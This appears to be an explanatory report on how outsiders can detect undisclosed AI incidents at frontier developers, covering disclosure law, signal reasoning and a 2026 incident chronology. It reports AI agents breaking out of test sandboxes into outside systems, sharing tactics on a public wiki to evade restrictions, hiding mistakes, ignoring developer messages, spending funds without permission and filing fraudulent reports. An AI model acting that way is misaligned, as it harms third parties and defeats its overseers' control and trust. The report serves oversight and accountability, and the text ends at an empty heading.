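# Indirect outside signs that an AI developer is hiding an internal incident

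## What an indirect signal is and how an incident could produce one

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models. Some of their most serious failures happen entirely inside the company, such as when a model acts outside the limits its developer set, an intruder gains access to confidential files, or a safeguard turns out not to have worked during a test. Outsiders usually cannot see such an incident, but they can see how the company behaves around that time, which may or may not indicate that something happened.

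Suppose a developer has promised a new model for March. In March it postpones the release, citing only "more testing", and within six weeks two of its safety leads resign. Perhaps a test went badly wrong in February, the company held the model back to investigate, and the two leads fell out with management over the response. Or perhaps the model cost too much to run, and the leads left to join a friend's start-up. Outsiders don't know whether the events are connected, but the events are still some evidence of an incident.

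### Incidents, signals and traces

An internal incident is a serious failure inside a developer, such as a model acting outside its permitted bounds, a security breach or a failed safeguard, whether or not it hurt anyone. This definition is broader than the one used by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) quotes the OECD, which uses "AI incident" only for events that lead to harm to people, infrastructure, rights, property or the environment, and "AI hazard" for events that could plausibly lead to an AI incident. A model that breaks out of its test environment and gets no further is only a hazard under the OECD's definition, but it counts as an internal incident here.

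An undisclosed incident is an internal incident that is not yet public. The developer may know about it and keep quiet, may have told a regulator in confidence, or may not know it happened. These cases look the same to newspaper readers but leave very different evidence.

That evidence comes in two forms, indirect signals and direct traces. An indirect signal is a visible change in what a developer does or says, or in who works there, that an internal incident could have caused. The postponed model counts as one even if the real cause was a shortage of chips. A direct trace is a record of the incident itself that sits outside the developer, such as log entries on another organisation's server. When OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, Hugging Face logged more than 17,000 events over five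 days, according to *The five-day gap*. The logs proved that an intrusion had happened, but Hugging Face could not tell from them whose model was responsible. After a resignation, by contrast, outsiders know which company is involved but not whether an incident happened.

### From incident to signal

For an incident to produce an indirect signal, five things have to happen in order:

1. An incident occurs.
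2. The developer detects it and recognises what it is.
3. The developer responds, for instance by halting a test, holding back a model, rewriting a policy or hiring security staff. Employees may respond too, by quarrelling with management or leaving.
4. Some part of the response shows on the outside.
5. An outsider notices the change and thinks it needs explaining.

Any step in this chain after the first can fail to happen. The developer's response may be very small. If engineers decide that a model's odd behaviour was a fault in the test set-up, they may close a gap in the network and carry on. A release can slip by two months without anyone outside knowing if the developer never announced a date. Even when a developer posts a reworded policy on its website, somebody has to compare it with the old version to notice the change. The records that would show what happened, such as activity logs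 and the model's written reasoning, stay with the developer. Ezell and colleagues point out that public incident databases usually lack them.

The most important break between an incident and a signal occurs at detection. If a developer doesn't know about an incident, it won't postpone a model or hire security staff in response, and nobody will resign over it, so the incident produces no organisational signal for outsiders to notice.

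OpenAI has said it learned of its agents' attack only after Hugging Face disclosed the breach, according to HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox, who reports and who answers* (2026). *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that once that case was public, other developers quickly found similar incidents that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. Anthropic, for example, reviewed more than 141,000 of its own records within days, according to Faegre Drinker's *AI Briefing*.

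Detection can also be partial. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reports that OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May, well before Hugging Face's disclosure. A company in that position has seen something but, by its own account, did not know what it was. A few employees may be worried before the organisation has decided anything, so any signal at that stage is more likely to be a leak or a resignation than a postponed product.

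The disclosure lag is the time between an incident and its becoming public. It consists of the time before the developer notices the incident and the time the developer then stays silent. Except in the half-aware cases, indirect signals can arise only during the period of silence. Direct traces can arise throughout the lag, since another organisation's server keeps its logs whether or not the developer has noticed the incident. A company with poor monitoring will therefore look calmer than one that catches its own failures and reacts to them, which is a problem for anyone who compares developers by their outward behaviour.

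### Why an incident can lawfully stay unpublished

Indirect signals are useful to outsiders because developers mostly do not have to publish internal incidents. Merken and Scarcella (2026) explain in the Reuters article *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* that no US law requires AI developers in general to disclose dangerous model behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm. Hoefer (2026) writes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that a White House task force said in October 2026 that developers must disclose incidents immediately, but then had to put an official in charge of designing a disclosure process.

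Narrower duties exist, mainly in California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53; in the EU AI Act's *Article 55*, together with the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which developers can sign to show they comply; and in the US securities and data-breach rules that Merken and Scarcella describe.

| Rule | What triggers it | Deadline | Who receives the report | Does the public see it? |
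|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour notice, an appropriate authority such as the police | No. An anonymised yearly summary starts in January 2027 |
| Article 55 (EU) | A "serious incident" involving a general-purpose model with systemic risk, the Act's term for the most powerful models | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days from awareness for signatories of the code | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No |
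| US securities rules | A cybersecurity incident that a public company judges material to its investors | Four business days | Investors | Yes |
| State data-breach laws (all 50 states) | A breach that exposes certain kinds of personal information | Varies by state | The people affected and, in some states, regulators | Only in part |

The gaps lie in the trigger column. California recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

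- unauthorised access to, modification of or theft of a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), if death or bodily injury results;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass, meaning more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
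- a model deceiving its own developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, and outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour.

So if a thief copied the weights of a frontier model and nobody got hurt, the theft would not be reportable as a theft. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, checked the Hugging Face breach against this list. The first three kinds require actual harm, which leaves deception. They thought the agents had arguably met some of the conditions for deception, but found it hard to argue that the breach demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk. California's officials took a similar view, and Mission Local quotes one telling a hearing in August 2026 that the breach "did not meet the threshold". New York and Illinois will introduce a shorter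 deadline of 72 hours at the start of 2027, with essentially the same definition. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, judge that no breakout so far has clearly met that definition.

The European trigger is broader and less clear. The AI Act's definition, quoted in DLA Piper (2025), covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental-rights obligations, and serious harm to property or the environment. It does not mention hacking, but the code of practice gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying its own weights out of the company. They have two days to report disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death and fifteen for the remaining harms. Fischer and Presta think the Act's definition arguably does not cover the Hugging Face breach,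 which OpenAI did report. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, hold that this breach was reportable but that future ones may not be.

Lawyers also disagree about how the rules apply to models still in testing, where many internal incidents would occur. The EU AI Act's *Recital 115* refers to incidents caused by "the development or use of the model". But the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and according to MLex (2026), it is unclear how the exemption applies to a model that escapes its test environment and reaches real systems. Zaheed Kara's policy brief for GovAI, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use, which suggests that the present rules can miss them.

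The securities rule is the only one of the four that requires a report directly to the public, and it applies only to public companies. Anthropic filed for a stock-market listing in October 2026 and would be subject to the rule once listed, but it would still decide for itself whether an incident is material. The data-breach laws cover only personal information, so they would not apply to a model that tampers with a developer's own test logs.

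Where a reporting duty does apply, the deadline generally runs from when the developer learns of the incident. SB 53 counts from discovery, and the code of practice counts from when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. A developer that has noticed nothing therefore misses no deadline. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* calls this an obvious weakness in a regime that depends on the provider noticing first. Because of this weakness, mandatory reports and organisational signals fail in the same cases, so neither can make up for the other.

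Many of the reports that do exist are kept confidential, so a developer can report an incident fully and on time without the public learning of it. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public-records law, and Article 55 puts whatever regulators obtain under the Act's confidentiality rules. TNW notes that the Commission confirmed OpenAI had filed a report on a different incident, but its spokesman would not say when the company had sent it.

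Developers have less legal room to hide some by-products of an incident. SB 53 requires a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish its safety framework, the policy that sets out which model capabilities it treats as dangerous and what safeguards they require. If the developer makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer can therefore often keep an incident secret legally, but if it materially changes its framework in response, it must publish the new version, and it takes a legal risk if it lies about the reasons.

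### How far a signal should move an outsider

Invented numbers can illustrate the earlier example of the postponed model. Suppose that 10 out of 100 quarters, drawn from various developers, contain an undisclosed incident. Ordinary troubles such as weak test scores cause a postponement in one quarter out of five, whether or not there is an incident. That gives 18 postponements in the 90 quarters without an incident and 2 in the 10 quarters with one. In the other 8 incident quarters, suppose the developer has noticed the incident in 6 and postpones a model because of it in 3 of those. In total, 5 of the 10 incident quarters have a postponement, compared with 18 of the other 90.

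The base rate is how often something occurs in general. Here it is 10% for undisclosed incidents and 23% for postponements. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the signal is when there is an undisclosed incident than when there is none. Here it is 50% divided by 20%, or 2.5. The 18 postponements that occurred without an incident are false alarms.

To update on a signal, an outsider multiplies:

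posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds of an incident, before the signal appears, are 10 to 90, or 1 to 9. Multiplying them by 2.5 gives 2.5 to 9, the same as the 5 to 18 in the count above, or a probability of about 22%. The postponement more than doubles the probability of an incident, but an innocent explanation is still more than three times as likely. A quarter without a postponement is weaker evidence. Of the 77 such quarters, 5 contain an incident, so the probability falls only from 10% to about 6.5%.

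If the developers in the example had detected none of their incidents, the 3 extra postponements would not have happened. The signal would then appear in 2 of the 10 incident quarters and 18 of the other 90, which is one in five in both cases. The likelihood ratio would be 1, so the outsider's estimate would stay at 10%.

The prior is the least certain number in any real calculation, because nobody has measured the true base rate. With the same likelihood ratio, a base rate of 1% gives a posterior of about 2.5%, while a base rate of 30% gives about 52%. The San Francisco broadcaster KQED asked how often models in development had gone rogue at companies that decided not to mention it, and concluded that no one in Sacramento or Washington could answer. An outsider can still say which direction a signal points and roughly how strongly, but a precise probability would be misleading.

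Three questions decide what any particular signal is worth.

The numerator of the likelihood ratio is how often an incident produces the signal, which depends on every step between the incident and the signal. A signal that needs a decision by senior management will be rarer than one that needs a single unhappy employee.

Most striking signals are weaker evidence of an incident than they first appear, because other things can also cause them. For example, safety researchers change jobs and models run late at companies where nothing has gone wrong.

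An indirect signal has to appear before the company discloses the incident. A safety lead who resigns a week after the company admits an incident is reacting to public news. Hindsight makes this test harder to apply, because once an incident is public, people search the preceding months and find a postponement that had a one-in-five chance of being there anyway. A fair test also has to count the quarters in which no incident came to light. There may also be very little time for a signal to appear. OpenAI says it learned of the Hugging Face attack from Hugging Face's announcement, and it went public five days later. Few companies rewrite a policy in five days, and a safety lead who decided to quit over the attack might not yet have told anyone.

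## How the undisclosed incidents of 2026 came to light

To test an indirect signal fairly, we need real incidents for which we know when each one happened, when the developer learned of it, and when the public did. There were more than a dozen in the summer and autumn of 2026, and many came to light because one disclosure led to another. Hugging Face noticed an intruder and disclosed it, which led OpenAI to find that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI's admission prompted Anthropic to search its records, where it found a fault at a testing vendor that OpenAI, Meta and Google also used. By late August, outsiders were searching the open web for more incidents.

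### The Hugging Face breach

*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) takes its dates from OpenAI's post-mortem. The main attack began on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer asking whether the breach had affected its data. One of OpenAI's internal monitoring tools raised an alert on 19 July. On 20 July the company found evidence that the attacking agents were its own, and on 21 July it said so publicly.

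OpenAI knew of its own part in the breach for only the last day or so of the five days between the two announcements, though all five look like days of silence.

OpenAI had earlier warnings. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (Von Arx, Slade Byrd, Kitts and colleagues, 2026) lists several in a timeline drawn from the company's own account. On 27 June a security alert flagged unusual network activity, and the staff who responded traced it to a set of model evaluations and decided not to stop the run. Between 4 and 6 July an internal server failed under load from agents, so OpenAI opened a security incident and rebuilt the server. The attack began two days later. OpenAI has conceded that, with hindsight, some early signs could have led it to respond sooner.

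Some people at OpenAI had seen agents misbehave by late June, but nobody seems to have understood how serious the problem was. At that stage, a leak was more likely than a postponed release.

### A fault at a shared testing vendor

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's admission, Anthropic began looking for similar cases in its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet, and halted all its hacking tests on the first day of the search. By 24 July it had found three incidents in which a Claude model, while taking a hacking test, had broken into a real organisation's systems. It began notifying the victims on 27 July but did not disclose the incidents publicly until 30 July, six days after finding them. The earliest incidents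 dated from April, so they had gone unnoticed for about three months or more.

Neither of the two victims Anthropic had reached by then had noticed anything, although the attacks had left direct traces. In one incident, a Claude model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen real systems ran the package, and PyPI's security systems removed it after about an hour. Several computers outside Anthropic therefore held a record of the incident, but apparently nobody connected the package with an AI developer.

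All three incidents happened in tests run with Irregular, an outside company that builds hacking exercises for AI developers. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the connection open. Constantin (2026) reports in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that Irregular warned the relevant developers in late July and later confirmed that the breaches at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google were all part of the same issue. Anthropic says that neither it nor Irregular knew of the open connection before Anthropic's own review, so that review probably prompted the warning to the other three developers.

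The four companies then disclosed their incidents separately. The breaches at OpenAI and Meta were public by the end of August. Google was last, confirming around 18 September that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems in May. If Google first heard of this from Irregular, it had by then known for about seven weeks.

Constantin points out that one badly configured test environment is much less alarming than four developers independently losing control of their models. This distinction matters for counting AI failures, but the shared cause also helps in testing indirect signals because it creates something close to a natural experiment. Several companies learned of the same fault at about the same time, and one published within a week while another took seven weeks. If indirect signals work, then in August and early September Google should have looked different from a company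 with nothing to hide. The comparison is imperfect because the breaches differed and Google may have learned of its own before Irregular's warning.

### What Anthropic's first search missed

The AI agent that Anthropic used for the July search overlooked a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff found them in August while assembling material for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the transcripts contained a fourth breach, which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had committed in January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The search found the same four breaches and nothing else as severe. Anthropic published the January case on 9 September.

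The January breach went unnoticed in Anthropic's own files for about seven months. The first search for exactly that kind of incident missed it, finding only three of the four breaches that Anthropic now knows about. Four breaches are too few to estimate how much such searches miss, but a developer's first count of its own incidents is clearly a minimum.

A month later, on 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described less serious cases. Models had run commands on a server through a flaw in its software, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions on data, and evaded limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House, but it named none of the organisations involved and called the real-world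 impact minimal.

One of the organisations, the Philadelphia Police Department, then identified itself and said that the model had submitted a false homicide tip through the department's website, as CP24's *Anthropic AI model submits false homicide tip to police website* (2026) reports. The model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had been assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it reached a page about an unsolved killing and wrote that it might have information about the case. The police system flagged the tip as spam and nobody passed it on to investigators, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Direct evidence of the incident therefore sat in a police inbox for two months. The police had handled the tip sensibly, since it was junk, and had no reason to ask whether a machine had written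 it.

The department called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Two months from 18 July is mid-September, which suggests Anthropic had known about the tip for roughly three weeks when it published.

Two other failures involving Anthropic's models came to light in different ways. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published a report on its own trials of Claude Mythos 5. In 9 of 43 runs, the model had gone beyond the intended scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI held the records and could publish them itself. An outside evaluator can therefore reveal an incident even if the developer would have preferred to wait, but only if the incident occurred in the evaluator's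 own tests.

The other case was a security breach by people. In April 2026 an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors at data-labelling companies had obtained an API key, a credential that lets software use a model, and were using models outside their assigned work. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that this access had been open for several weeks and that Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning of it. The contractors took no model weights and reached no customer data. The public learned of the breach only from a later risk report. It is one of the few cases in which the developer certainly knew early and said nothing for some time.

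### The German wiki

In late August, two researchers found an incident that OpenAI had not disclosed. Sydney Von Arx runs Nightingale, an AI safety non-profit, and Cormac Slade Byrd is a former quantitative trader who now does research. According to The Next Web's *No monitoring system caught the German wiki*, they were searching the open web for signs of unauthorised behaviour by AI agents. They had no tip-off and no access to OpenAI's systems.

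Von Arx and Slade Byrd found DSE wiki, a 25-year-old German-language site for programmers. It had received about 20 edits in the past decade, and then agents left about 18,000 posts on it within a few weeks. The agents gave themselves 3,700 different names, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026). Most of the edits were still in the wiki's public history, including those on pages a moderator had since deleted, so they could reconstruct what had happened almost day by day.

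The agents were working on timed research tasks, usually a series of five questions whose answers they had to look up online. They were supposed to read the web without writing to it, but they used the wiki to pool answers and share advice on getting round their restrictions. The first post appeared on 24 May. According to a timeline by the software developer Simon Willison, a human moderator noticed the posts on 2 June and removed them as spam. Activity surged on 16 June, with about 13,000 edits over the following week. By 19 June the agents had noticed that someone was deleting pages and had started making backup copies. They stopped on 22 June, apart from brief activity on 1 and 2 July.

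Like the Philadelphia police, the moderator saw the evidence months before anyone understood it. The moderator was looking after a website and had no reason to investigate OpenAI.

#### Whose agents were they?

The researchers could read what the agents had posted but not the agents' private reasoning, which stayed at OpenAI. They had to infer who was running the agents, and most of the links they found were circumstantial.

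About half of the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, such as OpenAIResearcher. A person or another company's model could also have chosen such names. A hoax seems unlikely, though, because the posts began months before anyone was looking, on a site that almost nobody visited.

Server logs showed that much of the traffic came from Microsoft Azure, the cloud service OpenAI relies on. This is weak evidence by itself, since Azure has many other customers. Some of the agents' traffic also came through Amazon's cloud, the hosting company DigitalOcean, and Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from.

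The Next Web finds the agents' behaviour more persuasive than the names or the addresses, because the agents shared tactics and backed up their pages in a way that an ordinary web-scraping program would not. This behaviour is good evidence that AI agents were cooperating, but it does little to identify who owned them, since agents from any developer might have done the same.

The most telling link came from the wiki's public log of visitors' addresses. Addresses related to OpenAI first appeared in the log on 21 June. The agents had made edits on 26 of the previous 30 days, but they stopped on 22 June. On 26 June, the log showed visits from 33 OpenAI-related addresses. Von Arx and colleagues concluded that OpenAI had discovered the message board and had probably shut the agents down.

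If the first visit and the stop were unrelated, and each was equally likely to fall on any of 30 days, the stop would come on the day of the visit or the day after about one time in 15. This calculation favors the researchers' theory, because the surge of 16 June may have made both events more likely that week. If both fell at random within the seven days from 16 to 22 June, the same coincidence would occur about one time in four.

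Later evidence strengthened the inference. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) reports similar agent activity in the public records of a web-security service. That activity collapsed on the same day as the activity on the wiki. The wiki's moderator could not have caused this, so something must have stopped the agents at their source, either a decision by OpenAI or the planned end of the run. A planned end would not explain why 33 addresses appeared on 26 June, which looks more like colleagues sharing a link.

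#### When did OpenAI know?

Reuters published the findings on 4 September, and OpenAI then confirmed the incident, which established that the agents were its own. The company did not say when it had learned of them. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) notes that unnamed employees told Reuters they had known for weeks. If the visitors on 21 June were OpenAI staff who understood what they were reading, the agents had run unnoticed for four weeks and OpenAI had then kept quiet for 75 days. The employees' account alone is evidence only that OpenAI kept quiet for some weeks.

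OpenAI was silent about the wiki while it was publicly explaining the Hugging Face breach. On 26 August it published its post-mortem of the breach, and the outside investigators it had invited published their own report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Neither report explicitly mentioned the wiki. The investigators spent six days in total at OpenAI, and their investigation covered 26 June to 13 July. Nearly all the activity on the wiki had ended by then. An outside investigation with a narrow scope can therefore be accurate about one incident and leave readers unaware of another.

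OpenAI said in its defence that it regarded the wiki incident as a case of misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) similar to cases it had already disclosed, and that the industry had no standard for reporting such cases. This defence has some merit, since the agents had mostly filled a nearly abandoned website with junk, which is much less serious than breaking into a company. But OpenAI evidently thought the incident serious enough to report to the European Commission, and a member of Congress said the company had refused to tell him whether it knew of other cases like the Hugging Face one.

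OpenAI's automated tools gave some warning of its agents' breakouts, with alerts on 27 June and 19 July. People misread the first alert, and the second came after the damage, a day before OpenAI identified its own agents. The Next Web therefore goes slightly too far when it argues that OpenAI and Anthropic found their agents' breakouts only through manual audits and outside researchers, and never by automated detection.

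### From one wiki to many sites

Within hours of the researchers publishing their data, Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, gave the data to his own AI agent and told the agent to search for the same odd names and repeated phrases elsewhere. According to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web*, he belongs to a volunteer group called Swarmchasers, which soon said it had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites.

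These finds are weaker evidence than the original one. Most consist of a few posts, and Axios reports that much of the material has no independent confirmation and that the volunteers have not linked most of the sites to any company. Searching for phrases from one known group of agents also tends to turn up similar text, whoever wrote it. Since 4 September, anyone could have faked a post by copying the agents' style, so only posts reliably dated before then are worth much as evidence.

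Some of the finds are more solid. *OpenAI's rogue AI agents used universities, wikis, and text‑sharing sites* (Nolan, 2026) describes close to 30 edits on a chemistry teacher's class wiki between May and July, and a public statistics page at Vanderbilt University that had recorded tens of thousands of requests from agents. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that Reuters counted ten further sites from the work of six investigators. These tallies probably overlap, so they should not be added together. OpenAI told ITPro that it was still reviewing its agents' activity, starting with the cases that had affected other organisations most.

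The biggest discovery that followed from the wiki concerned an attack that had been public for four months. On 11 and 12 May, someone uploaded more than 2,000 packages, many of them malicious, to RubyGems, a registry where programmers share software packages for the Ruby programming language. RubyGems stopped accepting new users for four days, and its security team announced the attack at once. Security companies named it "GemStuffer" and were puzzled by its purpose, since the packages collected information that British councils had already published.

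On 11 September, Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, attributed the attack to OpenAI's agents. Hundreds of the packages had "oai" in their names, and 15 listed "oai" as their author. Software that detects AI-written text classified the packages it checked as entirely machine-written, which suggests that an AI wrote them but doesn't identify the company behind it. The agents had also been doing the same sort of research task as the agents on the wiki, using similar methods. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, finds this similarity the most convincing evidence, because OpenAI had by then confirmed that the wiki agents were its own.

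He also sees two possible reasons why OpenAI had not told RubyGems about the attack. Either OpenAI had still not found it in its own logs, or it had found it and chosen not to get in touch. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before the Hugging Face hack* that OpenAI responded that the agents' tasks were benign. This response only describes what OpenAI had asked the agents to do, so both explanations remain possible.

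In a report published by the research organisation Transluce, Cable and colleagues traced the activity back further. The records they studied show agents using the web-security service from 6 March, with weaker evidence from November 2025. They also found attempts in May and June to hack three providers of public data, including an Australian government health agency, but no sign that any had succeeded. They could link two of the three to the agents on the wiki. On 23 September, the day the report was published, Australia's prime minister announced that OpenAI's agents had got into several government websites, and OpenAI acknowledged its involvement. The announcement probably concerned some of the same activity, which gave the outsiders' method official support in this case.

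Much of this attribution depends on the wiki. Researchers found names, targets and habits there that they could recognise elsewhere, and OpenAI's confirmation showed whose habits they were. Without the wiki, the RubyGems packages would probably still be seen as an unexplained attack by unknown people.

An incident leaves direct traces only if it touches somebody else's computer. Those traces rarely show whether the developer knew. The wiki was unusual because it had recorded OpenAI's own visits.

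### OpenAI's batches and its disclosure framework

On 16 September OpenAI published six more incidents and a procedure for disclosing others. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes models that hid their mistakes, looked for credentials without permission, put files on the public internet, or passed messages between training runs that were meant to be separate. In one case an unreleased model wrote itself instructions to ignore messages from its developer, and OpenAI found 27 examples of this. Some of the incidents happened entirely inside the company, so searching the web would not have revealed them. Before 16 September, outsiders could have had only indirect signs or leaks as evidence of them.

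Under the new framework, any employee can flag a suspected incident, and OpenAI's safety and alignment teams then decide how to handle it. OpenAI promises to publish a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure and within twelve if it needs a minor investigation. Cases that need a larger investigation, generally complex ones involving other organisations, will take longer. OpenAI may issue a first notice before it finishes investigating, but legal and security obligations can delay the details. If the reviewers overrule an employee who thinks the company should disclose an incident, the employee can appeal to senior leadership.

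If OpenAI keeps to these deadlines, minor incidents will become public before they can produce many indirect signs. The framework doesn't cover incidents that nobody at the company has noticed, because the process begins when someone flags a case. It also gives OpenAI the most time to disclose incidents that involve outsiders, which are often the ones outsiders most need to know about. The framework is voluntary, so OpenAI can change it.

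A month later OpenAI's disclosure page listed 19 incidents. According to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026), most had happened in May or June, and OpenAI had found or published them only months later. The company had added four that week, all from June, and had learned of three of them in August or September. In September, for instance, it discovered that a model had spent cryptocurrency on 26 June from a wallet it had no permission to use. The wording implies that OpenAI knew about the fourth before August, in which case it waited at least ten weeks to disclose it.

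The newest incident on the page dated from 6 October, when a model that OpenAI used to grade other models tried to submit fraudulent reports. OpenAI published it within ten days, much faster than any of its summer disclosures except its admission over Hugging Face. But a single case is little evidence of how the framework will work for an incident that would embarrass the company more.

### Which incidents could have produced organisational signals

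An incident can produce organisational signals, such as resignations or policy changes, only after the developer notices it. In most of these cases, the developer was unaware of the incident for most of the time before disclosure. The January breach at Anthropic was undisclosed for about eight months, but the company knew of it for six weeks at most, so the breach could not explain any resignations or policy changes between January and July.

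The cases that developers knew about and kept quiet are fewer, and other news obscures some of them. OpenAI may have known about the wiki from 21 June to 4 September, but from 21 July it was also dealing publicly with the Hugging Face breach. If a safety researcher resigned in August, the public scandal would explain it at least as well as the hidden incident. Only the first month, from 21 June to 20 July, offers a reasonably clean test of outside signs. Google's seven weeks are a cleaner test because Google had no public scandal of its own then, although the whole industry was under scrutiny. The contractor breach at Anthropic also offers a clean test, from April until the company's first disclosure on 30 July.

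All of these incidents eventually became public. The set therefore excludes any purely internal failure that a developer noticed and successfully hid, which is the situation where indirect signals would be most valuable. It can show whether a signal appeared in the known cases, but not how many other cases there were.

In the table, "kept quiet" means the developer appears to have known more than a week before the public did. Dates marked "probably" are inferences.

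| Group | Incident | When it happened | Developer learned | Public learned | Unnoticed, then silent | Route to the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept quiet | German wiki (OpenAI) | 24 May to 22 June | Probably 21 June | 4 September | 4 weeks, then up to 11 weeks | Outside researchers and Reuters |
| Kept quiet | Fourth June incident in the October batch (OpenAI) | June | Probably before August | Mid-October | Up to 2 months, then at least 10 weeks | OpenAI's disclosure page |
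| Kept quiet | Irregular tests (Google) | May | Probably late July | About 18 September | 2 to 3 months, then 7 weeks | Press report that Google confirmed |
| Kept quiet | Contractor access (Anthropic) | Spring 2026 | April, from an outside tip | Later, in a risk report | Several weeks, then an unknown period | Anthropic's own report |
| Kept quiet | Three June incidents in the October batch (OpenAI) | June | August or September | Mid-October | 1 to 4 months, then 2 to 11 weeks | OpenAI's disclosure page |
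| Kept quiet | January breach (Anthropic) | January | August | 9 September | About 7 months, then 1 to 6 weeks | Anthropic's own report |
| Kept quiet | False police tip (Anthropic) | 18 July | Probably mid-September | 9 October | 2 months, then about 3 weeks | Anthropic's own report |
| Not noticed, then disclosed within a week | Hugging Face breach (OpenAI) | 8 to 13 July | 20 July | 16 July (breach); 21 July (OpenAI's role) | 12 days, then 1 day | The victim |
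| Not noticed, then disclosed within a week | Three breaches in Irregular tests (Anthropic) | From April | 23 to 24 July | 30 July | 3 months or more for the earliest, then 6 days | Anthropic's own report |
| Unclear | Irregular tests (OpenAI and Meta) | May | Probably late July | By some point in August | 2 to 3 months, then up to 5 weeks | Separate disclosures |
| Unclear | RubyGems attack (OpenAI) | 5 May to 18 June | Unknown | 12 May (attack); 11 September (OpenAI's role) | Unknown | The victim, then outside researchers |
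| Unclear | Web-security records and Australian sites (OpenAI) | From 6 March | Unknown | 23 September | Unknown | Outside researchers and the Australian government |
| Unclear | AISI tests (Anthropic's model) | Before August | Unknown | 4 August | Unknown | The evaluator |
| Unclear | September batch of six (OpenAI) | From October 2025 | Unknown | 16 September | Unknown | OpenAI's own report |
| Unclear | Fraudulent grading reports (OpenAI) | 6 October | Unknown | By 16 October | 10 days at most in total | OpenAI's disclosure page |

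## Delayed releases and withdrawn models

An incident can delay a new model's release. Engineers may stop training while they find out what went wrong, and may then have to retrain the model or build new safeguards before launch. Staff who would have prepared the release may work on the investigation instead.

After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI immediately paused research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access, according to its paper *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Staff then reviewed the paused work item by item to decide what could safely resume. They also built a monitoring system that needs about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. OpenAI acknowledged that these changes had delayed its research.

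Developers rarely announce release dates, so outsiders miss most delays. OpenAI first named its Astra model publicly on 1 August 2026, six days before announcing that it would slow the model down.

A model that is never released may still be working well inside the company. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 researchers who clearly addressed the question expected developers to keep models capable of AI research for internal use.

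### Estimating when a model was due

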